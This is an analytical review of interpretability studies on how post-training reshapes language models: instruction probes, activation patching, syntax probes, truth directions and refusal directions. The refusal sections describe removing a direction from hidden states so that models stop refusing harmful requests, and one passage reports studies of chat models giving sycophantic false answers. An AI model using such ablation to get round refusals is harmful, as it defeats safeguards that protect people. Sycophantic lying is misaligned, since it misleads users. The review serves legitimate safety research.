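A random split would leave near-copies of the training instructions in the test data, so a split by vocabulary would be more informative. For example, the training set could contain every instruction that uses "antonym" and the test set every instruction that uses "opposite", with similar splits for the other tasks. If the word-only baseline then failed and the probe didn't, shared words couldn't explain the probe's success.

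Synonyms have similar vectors even before the first layer, however, so a probe might pass this test by recognising a familiar kind of word. A stricter test would use the same words for both tasks:

- Give the antonym of the adjective, not its comparative form.
- Give the comparative form of the adjective, not its antonym.

A classifier that only counts words can't do better than chance on these. If a probe trained on ordinary instructions succeeded on them, it would have to be detecting which task the model should perform.

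Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude from the base model's result that post-training doesn't introduce the separation between tasks. This holds whether the probe relies on wording or something more abstract. It is less clear that post-training leaves the separation unchanged, because accuracy is close to its ceiling at every stage and they don't report a test of probe transfer.

### Two layers at a time

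To find out whether the model uses the hidden state at the end of the instruction, Bigoulaeva and colleagues turned to activation patching:

1. Run the model on the full prompt and store the hidden states of the last instruction token.
2. Run it on the query alone, with a meaningless filler token in place of the instruction.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace the filler token's hidden state with the stored one at one or more layers.
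4. Measure how much the reciprocal rank of the correct answer rises. It is 1 if the model ranks the answer first, 1/2 if second, and 1/10 if tenth.

In the 1B base model, whose layers the paper numbers from 0 to 15, patching layers 4 and 8 together raised the reciprocal rank on the flight task by 0.17. Patching a single layer never raised it by more than 0.05, so the separate effects of the two layers add up to 0.10 at most. Patching layers 5, 8 and 10 raised it by 0.22.

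Bigoulaeva and colleagues call this superadditivity and report it for all models and tasks. They infer that information at different layers interacts nonlinearly. This is compatible with a successful linear probe, because the probe tests only how the task relates to the hidden state, while patching also involves everything the model does with that state afterwards.

The pattern has exceptions. After DPO, patching layer 3 of the 1B model raised the reciprocal rank on the antonym task by 0.11 and patching layer 0 raised it by 0.10, but patching both raised it by only 0.07. On the implicature and counting tasks, even the ten best combinations of one or two layers in each 1B model had an effect of 0.00, so there is little evidence that this one token was enough for those tasks.

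The statistical tests don't support a general claim either. For each of 100 prompts, the researchers recorded a 1 if the joint effect was at least as large as the sum of the separate effects, and a 0 if it wasn't. The natural comparison for the average score is 0.5, but their t-values match a comparison with 50, which an average of ones and zeros can never reach. This explains why the p-values are as small as 10⁻¹⁹⁹. For layers 4 and 8 on the flight task, the reported t-value of −993.4 corresponds to 57 of the 100 prompts scoring 1, which could easily be chance.

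The choice of measure can also produce superadditivity. Suppose each of two patches alone moves the answer from rank 20 to rank 10, a gain of 0.05 in reciprocal rank, and both together move it to rank 5. The joint gain is 0.15, more than the sum of the separate gains, although each patch just halves the rank. Measuring changes in the answer's logit, its score before ranking, avoids this problem and sometimes leads to a different result. On the metaphor task in the 1B base model, patching layer 0 alone raised the logit by 5.49 and layer 1 alone by 4.96, but patching both raised it by less than 5. Bigoulaeva and colleagues rely mainly on ranks because a patch with a long vector might raise the logits of all tokens.

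When patching two layers works better than patching one, the second patch at layer 8 may help by correcting drift in the filler token's states. After the first patch at layer 4, the model computes the token's later states without the instruction's words to attend to, so those states may drift away from the originals.

### How the instruction affects later layers

Bigoulaeva and colleagues then traced how information travels from the instruction to the answer, this time without changing any hidden states. For a given input, they replaced each nonlinear step with a linear map that produces the same result. This makes the model's output a sum over many paths that run from token to token through attention heads, which work in parallel within an attention step. To keep the number of paths manageable, they followed each head only to the token it attended to most, and kept only the paths that placed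 the correct answer among the top 100 tokens. Memory limits restricted this analysis to the 1B models.

The most common starting point for such paths was usually the last token of the instruction. In the flight task, it was instead the full stop after the first of the instruction's two sentences. The first sentence states the whole task, and the second only asks for "yes" or "no". This suggests that the model assembles an instruction as soon as it is complete, before it processes the query.

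They also compared which heads were active on these paths for the two adjective tasks. The table shows the overlap at the last instruction token, measured as the number of heads active in both tasks divided by the number active in at least one.

| 1B model | Layers 0–2 | Layers 6–9 | Layers 10–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| After DPO | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

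In the post-trained models, the early layers use nearly the same heads for both tasks, and the middle layers use quite different ones. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that the early layers build a representation of the instruction, which then selects the heads that process the query. They think the base model can already build this representation, but that the representation can select later computation only after instruction tuning.

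The results for layers 6 to 9 support a change of this kind. When the researchers followed each head to its two most attended tokens, the overlap in these layers was 0.93 in the base model and about 0.7 in the two post-trained models. In layers 10 to 15, however, the base model had the lower overlap, at 0.58 compared with 0.75 and 0.83. The base model also uses partly different heads for the two tasks, so it may already have some ability to select them. These figures come from one pair of tasks, and they show which heads were active but not whether the instruction's hidden state activated them.

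Researchers could test the claim more directly by taking the base model's hidden state at the end of an instruction and patching it into the instruction-tuned model at the same layer. If the tuned model answered as well as it does with its own hidden state, post-training would mainly have changed how the later layers use the instruction. If it answered much worse, the hidden state must have changed in a way that a probe with 98% accuracy on both models can't detect.

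## Syntax in base and instruction-tuned models: what probes read and what answers use

In OLMo-2, a probe could identify the requested task in both base and tuned models, but its accuracy didn't show whether either model used that information. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) compared what a linear probe can read from a sentence with what the model answers about the same sentence. They conclude that models encode more about sentence structure than their answers show, and that instruction tuning shifts the layer the answer depends on about ten layers later. The evidence for the first conclusion is strongest in one large model, where the result depends on how the researchers ask the question. The second conclusion was tested on only one base model and its tuned version.

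### Told and promised

In "John told Mary to leave", Mary should leave, while in "John promised Mary to leave", John should. Linguists call this relation "control", because the main verb determines which noun controls the missing subject of "leave". The first sentence shows object control, since Mary is the object of "told", and the second shows subject control.

The two sentences differ only in the verb, so a model that ignores the verb can't get both right. Always choosing the noun nearest to "leave" works for "told" but fails for "promised". Lu and colleagues suspect that models rely on this shortcut when they answer.

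Earlier evidence doesn't clearly support that. In *The Curious Case of Control*, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022) found object control about 50 times more often than subject control in a sample of web text. That imbalance should favour choosing the nearest noun, but the largest group of models they tested, including all the GPT-Neo models, did better on subject control, as if they were choosing the first noun.

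### Three measures on 48 sentences

Lu and colleagues wrote 48 sentences, 16 each in English, Chinese and German, half with subject control and half with object control. They took three measurements on each:

1. **The model's answer.** They ask who is understood to leave and compare the probabilities of the two names. In a second format, the model chooses between two paraphrases. The behaviour score is the average of the two formats.
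2. **The output-head readout.** Without asking a question, they compare the scores that the readout gives the two names at each layer. They report the best layer.
3. **The best linear probe.** They train probes on the hidden states of the two nouns and the second verb ("leave"), in five combinations at every layer. Each probe is tested on a sentence left out of its training, and they report the highest accuracy.

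The base version of Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.594 on answers, 0.708 on the readout and 0.938 with the best probe. The instruction-tuned version scored 0.510, 0.667 and 0.833. The three scores were in the same order in all seven models of the main comparison, apart from ties.

Some of this order would appear even if every measure were at chance, because the second and third are maximums. In Qwen3-0.6B, five combinations at each of 28 layers make 140 probes. If all 140 were independent and at chance on 48 sentences, the best would get about 33 right, or 0.69. The best of 28 readouts would reach about 0.65, while the answers would average 0.50. Neighbouring layers are similar, so taking the maximum inflates the real scores less than this. That inflation can't explain a probe accuracy of 0.833 or 0.938, but it could explain the 0.625 of the tuned Llama-3.2-1B.

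### Five pairs without a common pattern

Lu and colleagues report results for five base models and their tuned versions. They treat Gemma-4 E4B as a special case because its architecture differs in several ways.

| Model | Answers, base | Answers, tuned | Best probe, base | Best probe, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.594 | 0.510 | 0.938 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.708 | 0.771 | 0.986 | 0.958 |
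| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.573 | 0.510 | 0.812 | 0.625 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.708 | 0.708 | 0.958 | 0.750 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.562 | 0.469 | 0.604 | 0.667 |

They say that instruction tuning harms answers more than encoding, based on Qwen3-0.6B, where answers lost 14.1% of their original accuracy and the probe lost 11.2%. In percentage points, however, the probe lost more than the answers did (10.5 points compared with 8.4). When the probe's results are averaged over three random starts, its loss falls to 7.7 points, which is less than the answers' loss.

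Results from the other pairs are inconclusive. Both Llama probes got worse by far more than the answers did. In Qwen3-1.7B the answers improved while the probe got slightly worse, and in Gemma the opposite happened.

Even within Qwen3-0.6B, the results differ by language. After tuning, the model gave one more correct answer in English (out of 32), six fewer in Chinese and three fewer in German. The probe's accuracy fell from 0.938 to 0.812 in English but stayed at 1.000 in Chinese.

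Most of these differences are also small for a test with 48 sentences. The 95% confidence intervals for individual scores are 0.23 to 0.42 wide, wider than any change in the table. Comparing two models on the same sentences is more precise than comparing these intervals, but a difference of a few sentences between their scores could still easily be noise.

### The widest gap

The gap between probe and answers is widest for the tuned Qwen3-0.6B on subject-control questions. The model answered 6 of 24 correctly (0.250), while the best probe reached 0.903.

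An accuracy of 0.250 on a choice between two names is well below guessing, which suggests a preference for the wrong noun. We can check this by counting how often each model chose the first noun, John in the examples:

| Qwen3-0.6B | Subject control (first noun correct) | Object control (second noun correct) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 17 of 24 | 15 of 24 | 32 of 48 |
| Tuned | 6 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 16 of 48 |

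The base model tended to choose the first noun and the tuned model the second, but the verb had little effect on either model's choice. This change lowered accuracy on subject control from 0.708 to 0.250 and raised it on object control from 0.375 to 0.583. So the nearest-noun shortcut might describe the tuned model, but the base model tended to choose the farther noun, as the GPT-Neo models did.

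The probe's score of 0.903 also makes it look more accurate than it is. Lu and colleagues chose its layer and combination of hidden states by accuracy on subject-control sentences alone. A probe that labelled every sentence as subject control would score 1.000 on these. With this combination, no layer averaged more than 0.792 over both kinds of sentence, so the same probe can't have scored above 0.68 on object-control sentences.

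### What the probes had to learn

The probe must identify which noun is the controller. The controller is always the first noun in the subject-control sentences and always the second in the others, so a probe can succeed by using the main verb, without any information about who leaves.

In both versions of Qwen3-0.6B, the best probe used the hidden states of the two nouns. The verb comes after "John", so only the hidden state of "Mary" can reflect it. But at "Mary" the model hasn't processed "to leave", and the sentence could still turn out to be "John promised Mary a pony". These probes must therefore be reading the verb, or at most a prediction of what will follow from it.

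A probe could score high just by memorising verbs. The 24 subject-control sentences use only nine different verbs, and all eight German ones use *versprach* ("promised"). A rule that predicts subject control if the verb appears in another subject-control sentence, and object control otherwise, would get 42 to 44 of the 48 sentences right, an accuracy of 0.88 to 0.92. The best probe on the Qwen3-0.6B base model got 45 right.

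Lu and colleagues tested for memorisation by holding out every sentence with a given verb. The table shows accuracy on subject-control sentences, averaged over three random starts.

| Model | One sentence held out | Whole verb held out |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B base | 0.917 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-0.6B tuned | 0.903 | 0.472 |
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 0.917 | 0.250 |
| Llama-3.2-1B tuned | 0.625 | 0.083 |
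| Qwen3-14B tuned | 0.986 | 0.972 |

Both Gemma models failed in a similar way. Only the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model passed.

The test may be a little too harsh. When *versprach* is held out, every German sentence in the training data has object control. A probe could learn to associate German with object control and then get all eight held-out sentences wrong, which may be why some scores are far below 0.5. A fairer test would use several subject-control verbs in each language.

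Object-control accuracy hardly changed in any model, but this result is not very informative. The 24 object-control sentences use at least 23 different verbs, so holding out a verb is nearly the same as holding out one sentence.

These checks remove most of the widest gap. The probe scores 0.472 on new verbs. When Lu and colleagues presented the answer options in both orders and averaged the results, the same model scored 0.500 or 0.646 on subject control, depending on the response format.

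### The 14-billion-parameter model

The result for the tuned Qwen3-14B is much stronger. Its probes stayed above 0.9 on subject control from layer 12 to layer 25 of 40, even when whole verbs were held out of training. They could classify *versprach* after training only on English and Chinese examples of subject control, which they couldn't have done by memorising a list of verbs.

The probe may still be detecting a type of verb, such as verbs of commitment, rather than the person who will leave. Passive sentences could distinguish the two. In "Mary was told by John to leave", the verb is still "told", but the controller is now the first noun. If a probe trained on active sentences predicted John, it would be reading the verb type, while if it predicted Mary, it would have to be reading something closer to the controller itself. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme used such passives to test answers,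 but Lu and colleagues didn't use them to test probes.

Whether this model fails to use the information depends on how the question is asked. It scored 0.792 on subject control when asked directly and 0.583 when choosing between paraphrases. In Lu and colleagues' example, the paraphrase about the first noun is always option A. If all the sentences followed that order, a preference for option B would lower accuracy on subject control and raise it on object control, where the model scored 0.958.

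When the options were presented in both orders, the 14B instruction-tuned model scored 0.938 and 0.958 on subject control in two formats, close to the probe's 1.000. It scored only 0.500 in another format, which used a single order. The model seems to encode the distinction and can usually act on it, but it fails when asked in some ways. This gap between decodability and answers is real, but it doesn't mean the model is inherently unable to use the information. Lu and colleagues didn't test the 14B base model, so we can't tell from this result what instruction tuning did.

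### The ten-layer shift

To find the layers that affect the answer, Lu and colleagues used activation patching:

1. Choose a sentence that the model got wrong and a donor sentence in the same language with the same type of control.
2. Copy the donor's hidden states for the two nouns and the second verb into the other sentence's run at one layer.
3. Record how often this corrects the answer when the model had answered the donor sentence correctly, and subtract the rate for donors it had answered incorrectly.

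The difference, called the lift, should be positive if the copied states carry something that leads to correct answers. The table shows the results for subject-control questions.

| Model | Best probe layer | Layer with the largest lift | Largest lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 7 | 9 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-0.6B base | 18 | 18–20 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-0.6B tuned | 16 | 26 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-14B tuned | 17 | 27 | 0.19 |

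Patching worked best at or near the best probe layer in the base models, and ten layers later in the tuned models. Lu and colleagues infer that tuning delays when the model can use the information for its answer.

Qwen3-0.6B is the only model that allows a direct comparison between base and tuned versions. Its largest lift moved from layers 18–20 in the base version to layer 26 in the tuned version, a shift of six to eight layers. In the tuned version, the largest lift is ten layers after the best probe layer, partly because the best probe layer moved two layers earlier. For subject control alone, the tuned version's best probe was at layer 19, which reduces the distance to seven layers.

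The experiment also started patching at each model's best probe layer and moved towards the output, so it couldn't show whether patching an earlier layer might have worked even better in the base models.

The samples are also small. The Qwen3-0.6B base model got only seven subject-control questions wrong, so its lift depends on corrections to those seven sentences. The tuned model got 18 wrong, but only six sentences it answered correctly were available as donors.

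In the 14B model, the distance between the two peaks means little because the ranges around them overlap. The probes were accurate from layers 12 to 25, and the lift was between about 0.14 and 0.19 from layers 22 to 27. At layer 27, where the lift for subject control was highest, the lift for object control was −0.42. If the copied states simply carried the correct controller, they should have helped with both.

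Lu and colleagues also pushed the tuned Qwen3-0.6B's hidden states along the probe's direction, but none of the 18 wrong answers changed at any strength they tried. This suggests that such a push isn't enough to change the answer, as one would expect if the probe mainly recognises verbs.

A larger study supports a later shift in general, though not its size. Zhou (2026), in *The Convergence Gap*, compared six base models with their tuned versions, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. At each layer ℓ, Zhou estimated the model's next-token probabilities and measured their distance from its final prediction,

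KL(p_ℓ ‖ p_L) = Σ p_ℓ(t) log[p_ℓ(t) / p_L(t)]

where t runs over the possible next tokens and L is the last layer. The distance is zero once a layer's prediction matches the final one. It stayed larger in the tuned models until later in the network, even when Zhou compared only cases with similar final confidence.

The difference depends partly on the prompt and the text. When four pairs of base and tuned models processed the same text, written by the tuned models, the difference was 1.18 with the chat format and 0.55 without it. On text written by the base models, with final confidence matched, it was 0.03, which is compatible with zero. Zhou's measure also covers every kind of next-token prediction, so it can't show when a model starts to use information about control.

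### Larger models and other kinds of grammar

*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) compared base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen-7B, using thousands of sentence pairs such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". The two versions had nearly the same probe scores at every layer, but the chat models were better at choosing the grammatical sentence when asked.

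The opposite happened in Llama-3.2-3B, where the answers stayed the same and the probe's score declined. The difference could be due to model size or to the much larger set of sentences. The probes also averaged about 97% on syntax across the models, so a ceiling effect may have hidden small changes.

He et al. treat probe accuracy as a measure of the model's linguistic competence, and its answers to prompts as a measure of performance. But the probe is trained on labelled examples of the exact contrast being tested, while the model has to infer the task from the prompt. This difference may explain part of the gap between probe accuracy and the accuracy of the model's answers.

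Instruction tuning doesn't always have a near-zero effect on probing results. In *Holmes*, Waldis et al. (2024) probed more than 50 models and found that instruction tuning significantly affected the results, particularly for word forms and syntax.

### Do better syntax probes predict better grammar?

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models with better probe scores also make better grammatical choices, as they might if they relied on the structure that probes find. The study covered 32 pre-trained models with up to 8 billion parameters. None had been instruction-tuned, so it doesn't show the effect of tuning.

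To recover a sentence's grammatical tree, they trained two versions of the distance-based structural probe used on BERT, and a third probe that predicts which word each word depends on. To test grammatical choices, they used BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 English sentence pairs. A model passes a pair if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

None of the probes significantly predicted overall BLiMP accuracy. The standard distance probe explained about 5% of the variation in accuracy between models after adjustment for chance, and the word-dependency probe explained none. But with 32 models, the test could easily miss a moderate relationship. The distance probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.58.

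Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only agreement between words like "herself" and the nouns they refer to showed a significant relationship, and it did so with both distance probes. But a control probe that Agarwal and colleagues trained to recover similarities in word meaning predicted accuracy on irregular word forms. A single correlation of this kind is therefore weak evidence that a model uses its syntactic representations.

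They then checked, for each sentence in four difficult sets, whether the distance probe had found the grammatical link most relevant to the choice, such as the link between a subject and its verb. In three of the four sets, the probe and the model both succeeded or both failed only 40% to 60% of the time for most models, compared with the 50% expected if two independent coin flips decided the outcomes.

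This is stronger evidence than the comparison between models because it concerns the same sentences and the same part of the tree, but it doesn't show that models answer without using syntax. A model could use the link in a form that the probe doesn't detect, or compute the right link and still pick the ungrammatical sentence because its words are more common. Agarwal and colleagues didn't change the hidden states, so they couldn't distinguish these explanations.

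### A coding model and a general model

Two tuned models can also differ in which layer best separates their instructions. Zhang and Rayz (2026), in *From Execution to Education*, compared two 48-layer models, the programming model Qwen3-Coder-Next and the general-purpose Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct. They asked each model to rewrite 2,520 programming tasks in four ways: to make them harder or easier, or to move them up or down Bloom's taxonomy, a six-level scale of thinking skills from remembering to creating.

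At each layer, they measured how well the hidden states separated opposite instructions, using Fisher's ratio:

(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages for the two instructions, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances around them.

| Model | Peak layer, harder or easier | Peak layer, up or down Bloom's scale |
|---|---|---|
| General | 29 | 28 |
| Coding | 28 | 36 |

The coding model's later peak therefore appears for only one of the two contrasts. For the other, the models peak one layer apart.

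The separation is also weak, with a highest ratio of 0.03 in the general model. At that ratio, a linear rule using a single direction with equal variances would classify about 55% of the prompts correctly. A trained probe could do much better by combining many directions, and its accuracy might peak at a different layer. Zhang and Rayz didn't train such a probe or test whether the layers they identified affect the output.

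Clearer separation didn't reliably come with better control either. When asked for the higher levels of Bloom's scale, the general model reached them in 79% of cases and the coding model in 63%. For the lower levels, the figures were only 29% and 25%.

The two models appear to share a base, but neither was trained from the other. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the coding model was trained from the pre-trained Qwen3-Next base, and the general model is the instruction-tuned release in the same family.

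The coding model then had further pre-training on trillions of tokens of text, much of it code. The next steps were instruction tuning, training several specialist models, and distilling their abilities back into one model. Any of these steps could have moved the peak to layer 36. Zhang and Rayz didn't measure the base model, so it is also possible that the peak was already late there and the general model's training moved it earlier.

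## Truth, refusal and preference: whether base-model directions survive post-training

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), Du, Li and colleagues, unlike Zhang and Rayz, compared base models directly with their post-trained versions. They extracted a truth direction and a refusal direction from each base model and tested both on the post-trained version. The truth direction worked about as well as the one extracted from the post-trained model itself. The refusal direction mostly failed to transfer, but this is harder to interpret because the base and post-trained refusal directions came from different prompt formats.

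Du and colleagues mainly compared Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 with the Instruct versions from the same developers. They also tested versions whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and for refusal they added Qwen-1.5-0.5B and Gemma-2-9B. Another team trained the SFT version of Llama from the same base model on the public Tülu 3 dataset, so it isn't an earlier stage of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

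### A truth direction from two averages

The truth experiments used short statements on six topics, such as "The city of Paris is in France". For each model, Du and colleagues took the hidden state of the last token at layer 12 in Llama or layer 13 in Mistral, which they chose with activation patching. The truth direction is the difference between two averages:

t = (mean hidden state of true statements) − (mean hidden state of false statements)

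To classify a new statement, they computed p = sigmoid(h·t). They took t from five topics and tested it on the sixth, so a direction that only worked for cities would fail on chemical elements. These are the accuracies for Llama, in percent:

| Test topic | Base direction on base | Instruct direction on Instruct | Base direction on Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish words | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
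| Inventors | 92.7 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Animals | 97.2 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Chemical elements | 92.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| Scientific facts | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

On the Instruct model, the base direction averaged 93.2% and the model's own direction 92.7%. In Mistral, the averages were 89.0% and 87.2%. The base direction can score higher than the model's own because neither is optimised for the test topic. Some of the differences are also tiny, such as the 2.3 points on animals, which amount to about four statements.

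On cities, the same base direction classified 81.1% of statements correctly in the base model and 95.9% in the Instruct model, a change that the direction alone would not show. Post-training may have moved true and false statements farther apart along t. Or it may only have shifted all of them, which can change accuracy because the formula has no offset b and its boundary is therefore fixed. AUC would distinguish the two explanations because such shifts don't affect it.

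Du and colleagues then tested whether the direction affects the model's answers. They added t to the hidden states of false statements at layers 8 to 12, subtracted it for true ones, and checked whether the answer flipped between "TRUE" and "FALSE". For false statements, the intervention effect is

(D_after − D_before) / (1 − D_before)

where D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". If D rises from −0.90 to 0.62, the effect is 1.52/1.90 = 0.80, and a complete flip would score 1. In Llama Instruct, the base direction had effects of 0.66 to 0.90 and the model's own direction 0.62 to 0.88. On no topic did the two differ by more than 0.04.

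This is better evidence than the classification result, because it shows that the post-trained model's later layers still respond to the base model's direction. What the direction represents is less certain, because the main text and the appendix are inconsistent about whether Du and colleagues put solved examples before the statements when they extracted t. If they did, t may partly encode the word the model is about to output.

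The paper also reports cross-model patching, which was missing for OLMo-2. Copying hidden states for facts from a base model into its post-trained version almost always had the expected effect on the answer, but copying in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the base model's representations of facts and adds new ones, which the base model can't use.

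### The same truth, read differently

Post-training could change how a model's answers depend on the truth direction even if the base model already had that direction. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this on six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions, using negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Linear probes identified the true statements at or near ceiling accuracy in every model. Several base models still answered poorly, and post-training fixed their answers.

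To find the source of the improvement, Laubrock copied hidden states between base and post-trained models at selected tokens. From the middle layers on, the improvement came from the tokens after the statement rather than the statement's own tokens. In earlier layers, the statement's hidden states also contributed, strongly in one of the four models tested. So post-training mostly changed how the model uses a truth value it had already computed.

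Such a change can also make answers worse. Laubrock asked the same models whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but post-training lowered the sensitivity of the answers by 0.34 standard deviations on average. Simple word counts did at least as well as the probes, so the models' answers didn't reflect information that was easy to find in the text.

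Other kinds of falsehood may not share the direction that Du and colleagues found. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied sycophantic lying, where a model gives one answer to a science question when asked plainly but switches to a wrong answer after the user says they believe it. They trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and tested them on these lies. The probes had an AUC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, compared with 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions.

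Post-training therefore seems to have moved sycophantic lies away from other falsehoods in hidden-state space. A single probe trained on every kind of falsehood still detected all of them well, including sycophantic lies, so the information was still present. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, but a correlation between geometry and behaviour can't establish that. Even in the base models, an AUC of 0.74 is too low for reliable lie detection.

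### A refusal direction that mostly fails to transfer

Du and colleagues extracted the refusal direction r in much the same way, as the average hidden state for 128 harmful requests minus the average for 128 ordinary ones. They computed a candidate for every layer and token position and kept the most effective one.

To make a model refuse, they added r to the hidden states at the layer it came from. To stop it from refusing, they removed the component along r at every layer,

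h − r̂(r̂·h)

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. They then counted how many of 100 responses began with a phrase such as "I can't". The table gives the percentage of refusals.

| Model and test | No intervention | Own direction | Base direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Instruct, remove on harmful requests | 98 | 1 | 95 |
| Llama Instruct, add on harmless requests | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| Llama SFT, remove on harmful requests | 99 | 79 | 99 |
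| Llama SFT, add on harmless requests | 1 | 100 | 85 |
| Gemma Instruct, remove on harmful requests | 98 | 0 | 87 |
| Gemma Instruct, add on harmless requests | 2 | 75 | 9 |
| Qwen Chat, remove on harmful requests | 85 | 4 | 13 |
| Qwen Chat, add on harmless requests | 3 | 68 | 27 |

In Llama Instruct and Gemma, the models' own directions controlled refusal almost completely, while directions from their base models had very little effect. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction.

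Two rows don't fit the pattern. Removing the base direction from Qwen cut refusals from 85% to 13%, nearly as much as removing Qwen's own direction did, although Du and colleagues count this as a failure. Adding the base direction to the SFT version of Llama made it refuse 85% of harmless requests. Du and colleagues suggest that the SFT model is more inclined to refuse, and that preference optimisation may have reduced this tendency in the Instruct model. That is possible, but the two models also had different developers and training data.

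The base direction was also weak in the model it came from. Removing it from the Llama base model lowered refusals of harmful requests only from 21% to 17%, and adding it raised refusals of harmless ones from 1% to 59%. Because the base model seldom refuses, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests may mostly reflect the topic of the requests and have little to do with how the model responds.

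Du and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues, who found that an Instruct model's refusal direction does transfer to the base model. The base model's later layers can apparently already turn that direction into a refusal, so post-training may mainly cause the earlier layers to produce it when a request is harmful. For truth, by contrast, the base model already produces the direction and responds to it.

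### Different formats, different directions

Du and colleagues report a very low cosine similarity between the base and post-trained refusal directions, but post-training isn't the only possible cause. They read the fourth-last token of a plain dialogue format in the Llama base model, and the last token of the official chat format in the Instruct model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that changing the prompt can have a large effect even within a single model. Adding an instruction to judge correctness made truth probes for factual statements almost orthogonal to probes trained without it, although the old probes still worked to some extent.

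Tsatsos avoided this problem by giving both models identical raw text and averaging over the same eight tokens. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by only 24° between Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version, a cosine of about 0.91. Du and colleagues compared the same two models, but with different datasets and layers as well as a different prompt format, so format may not explain the whole discrepancy. Measuring the angle between the directions found with each format in the Instruct model would show how much of the discrepancy format can explain.

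Tsatsos classified requests, whereas Du and colleagues used the refusal direction only to change behaviour. A post-trained model could keep the old direction for harmful content but use a new one to trigger refusals. A base-model probe would then still flag harmful requests correctly, but steering along the old direction would not affect refusals.

A low cosine similarity between the base and post-trained refusal directions is weak evidence even that behaviour has changed, since a model may have several refusal directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that geometrically distinct directions can produce the same refusal rate, differing mainly in the style of the refusals.

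### Why a failed transfer is not a missing property

A probe trained on the base model can fail on the fine-tuned model even when the property is as easy to decode as before. If the activations for two classes form round clouds, and fine-tuning rotates the line between their centres by an angle θ, the separation along the old probe's direction is multiplied by cos θ. For centres four standard deviations apart, the old probe's accuracy becomes Φ(2 cos θ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A new probe trained on the fine-tuned model has an accuracy of Φ(2) at any angle.

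| Rotation | Transferred probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 30° | 95.8% | 97.7% |
| 60° | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| 90° | 50.0% | 97.7% |
| 120° | 15.9% | 97.7% |

If fine-tuning rotates a property's direction by 90°, the base-model probe performs at chance even though the information is intact. At 120° the probe is usually wrong, which shows that the property is still there. Chance accuracy can mean either rotation or loss, and distinguishing them requires retraining the probe on the fine-tuned model. If the retrained probe also fails, the property is no longer linearly decodable at that layer and token, but it may survive in a nonlinear form or at another token.

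Training a new probe on the fine-tuned model is useful even when the base model's probe appears to transfer. On OR-Bench, Tsatsos's probe trained on base Llama scored an AUC of 0.669 on the base model and 0.693 on the Instruct model. A probe trained on the Instruct model reached 0.752, so the base model's probe missed most of the improvement.

A transferred probe can also fail because the two models' hidden states differ in mean or scale. Laubrock therefore standardises each model's hidden states with that model's own means and standard deviations, so that only the direction matters. He measures how much worse a transferred probe performs than one trained and tested on the same model, and averages the drop over transfers from base to post-trained and from post-trained to base.

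The angle between two probes is a poor substitute for such a test, because it counts directions along which the hidden states hardly vary. Ying and colleagues weight the cosine by Σ, the covariance of the test data:

uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

The covariance-weighted cosine equals the correlation between the scores that two probes, u and v, give to the same inputs. Suppose u = (1, 3), v = (1, −3), and the two input coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 0.01. The ordinary cosine is −0.80, so the probes look almost opposed. The weighted cosine is 0.83, because the probes differ only in the sign of their weight on a coordinate that barely varies. When probes trained on one dataset were tested on another within Llama-3.3-70B, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

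Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) found in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* that probes trained on base models can sometimes transfer to the instruction-tuned versions even where behaviour has changed completely, recovering information that the tuned models decline to state.

### Preferences before preference training

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, found that much of a model's representation of response quality exists before preference optimisation. They trained linear probes on base models and their preference-optimised versions to predict which of two responses annotators had chosen. The accuracies below are averages over three runs, and chance is 50%.

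| Model | HH-RLHF, base | HH-RLHF, optimised | Nectar, base | Nectar, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.2% | 57.7% | 77.7% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.5% | 61.0% | 79.0% | 80.4% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 57.7% | 59.4% | 75.3% | 76.3% |

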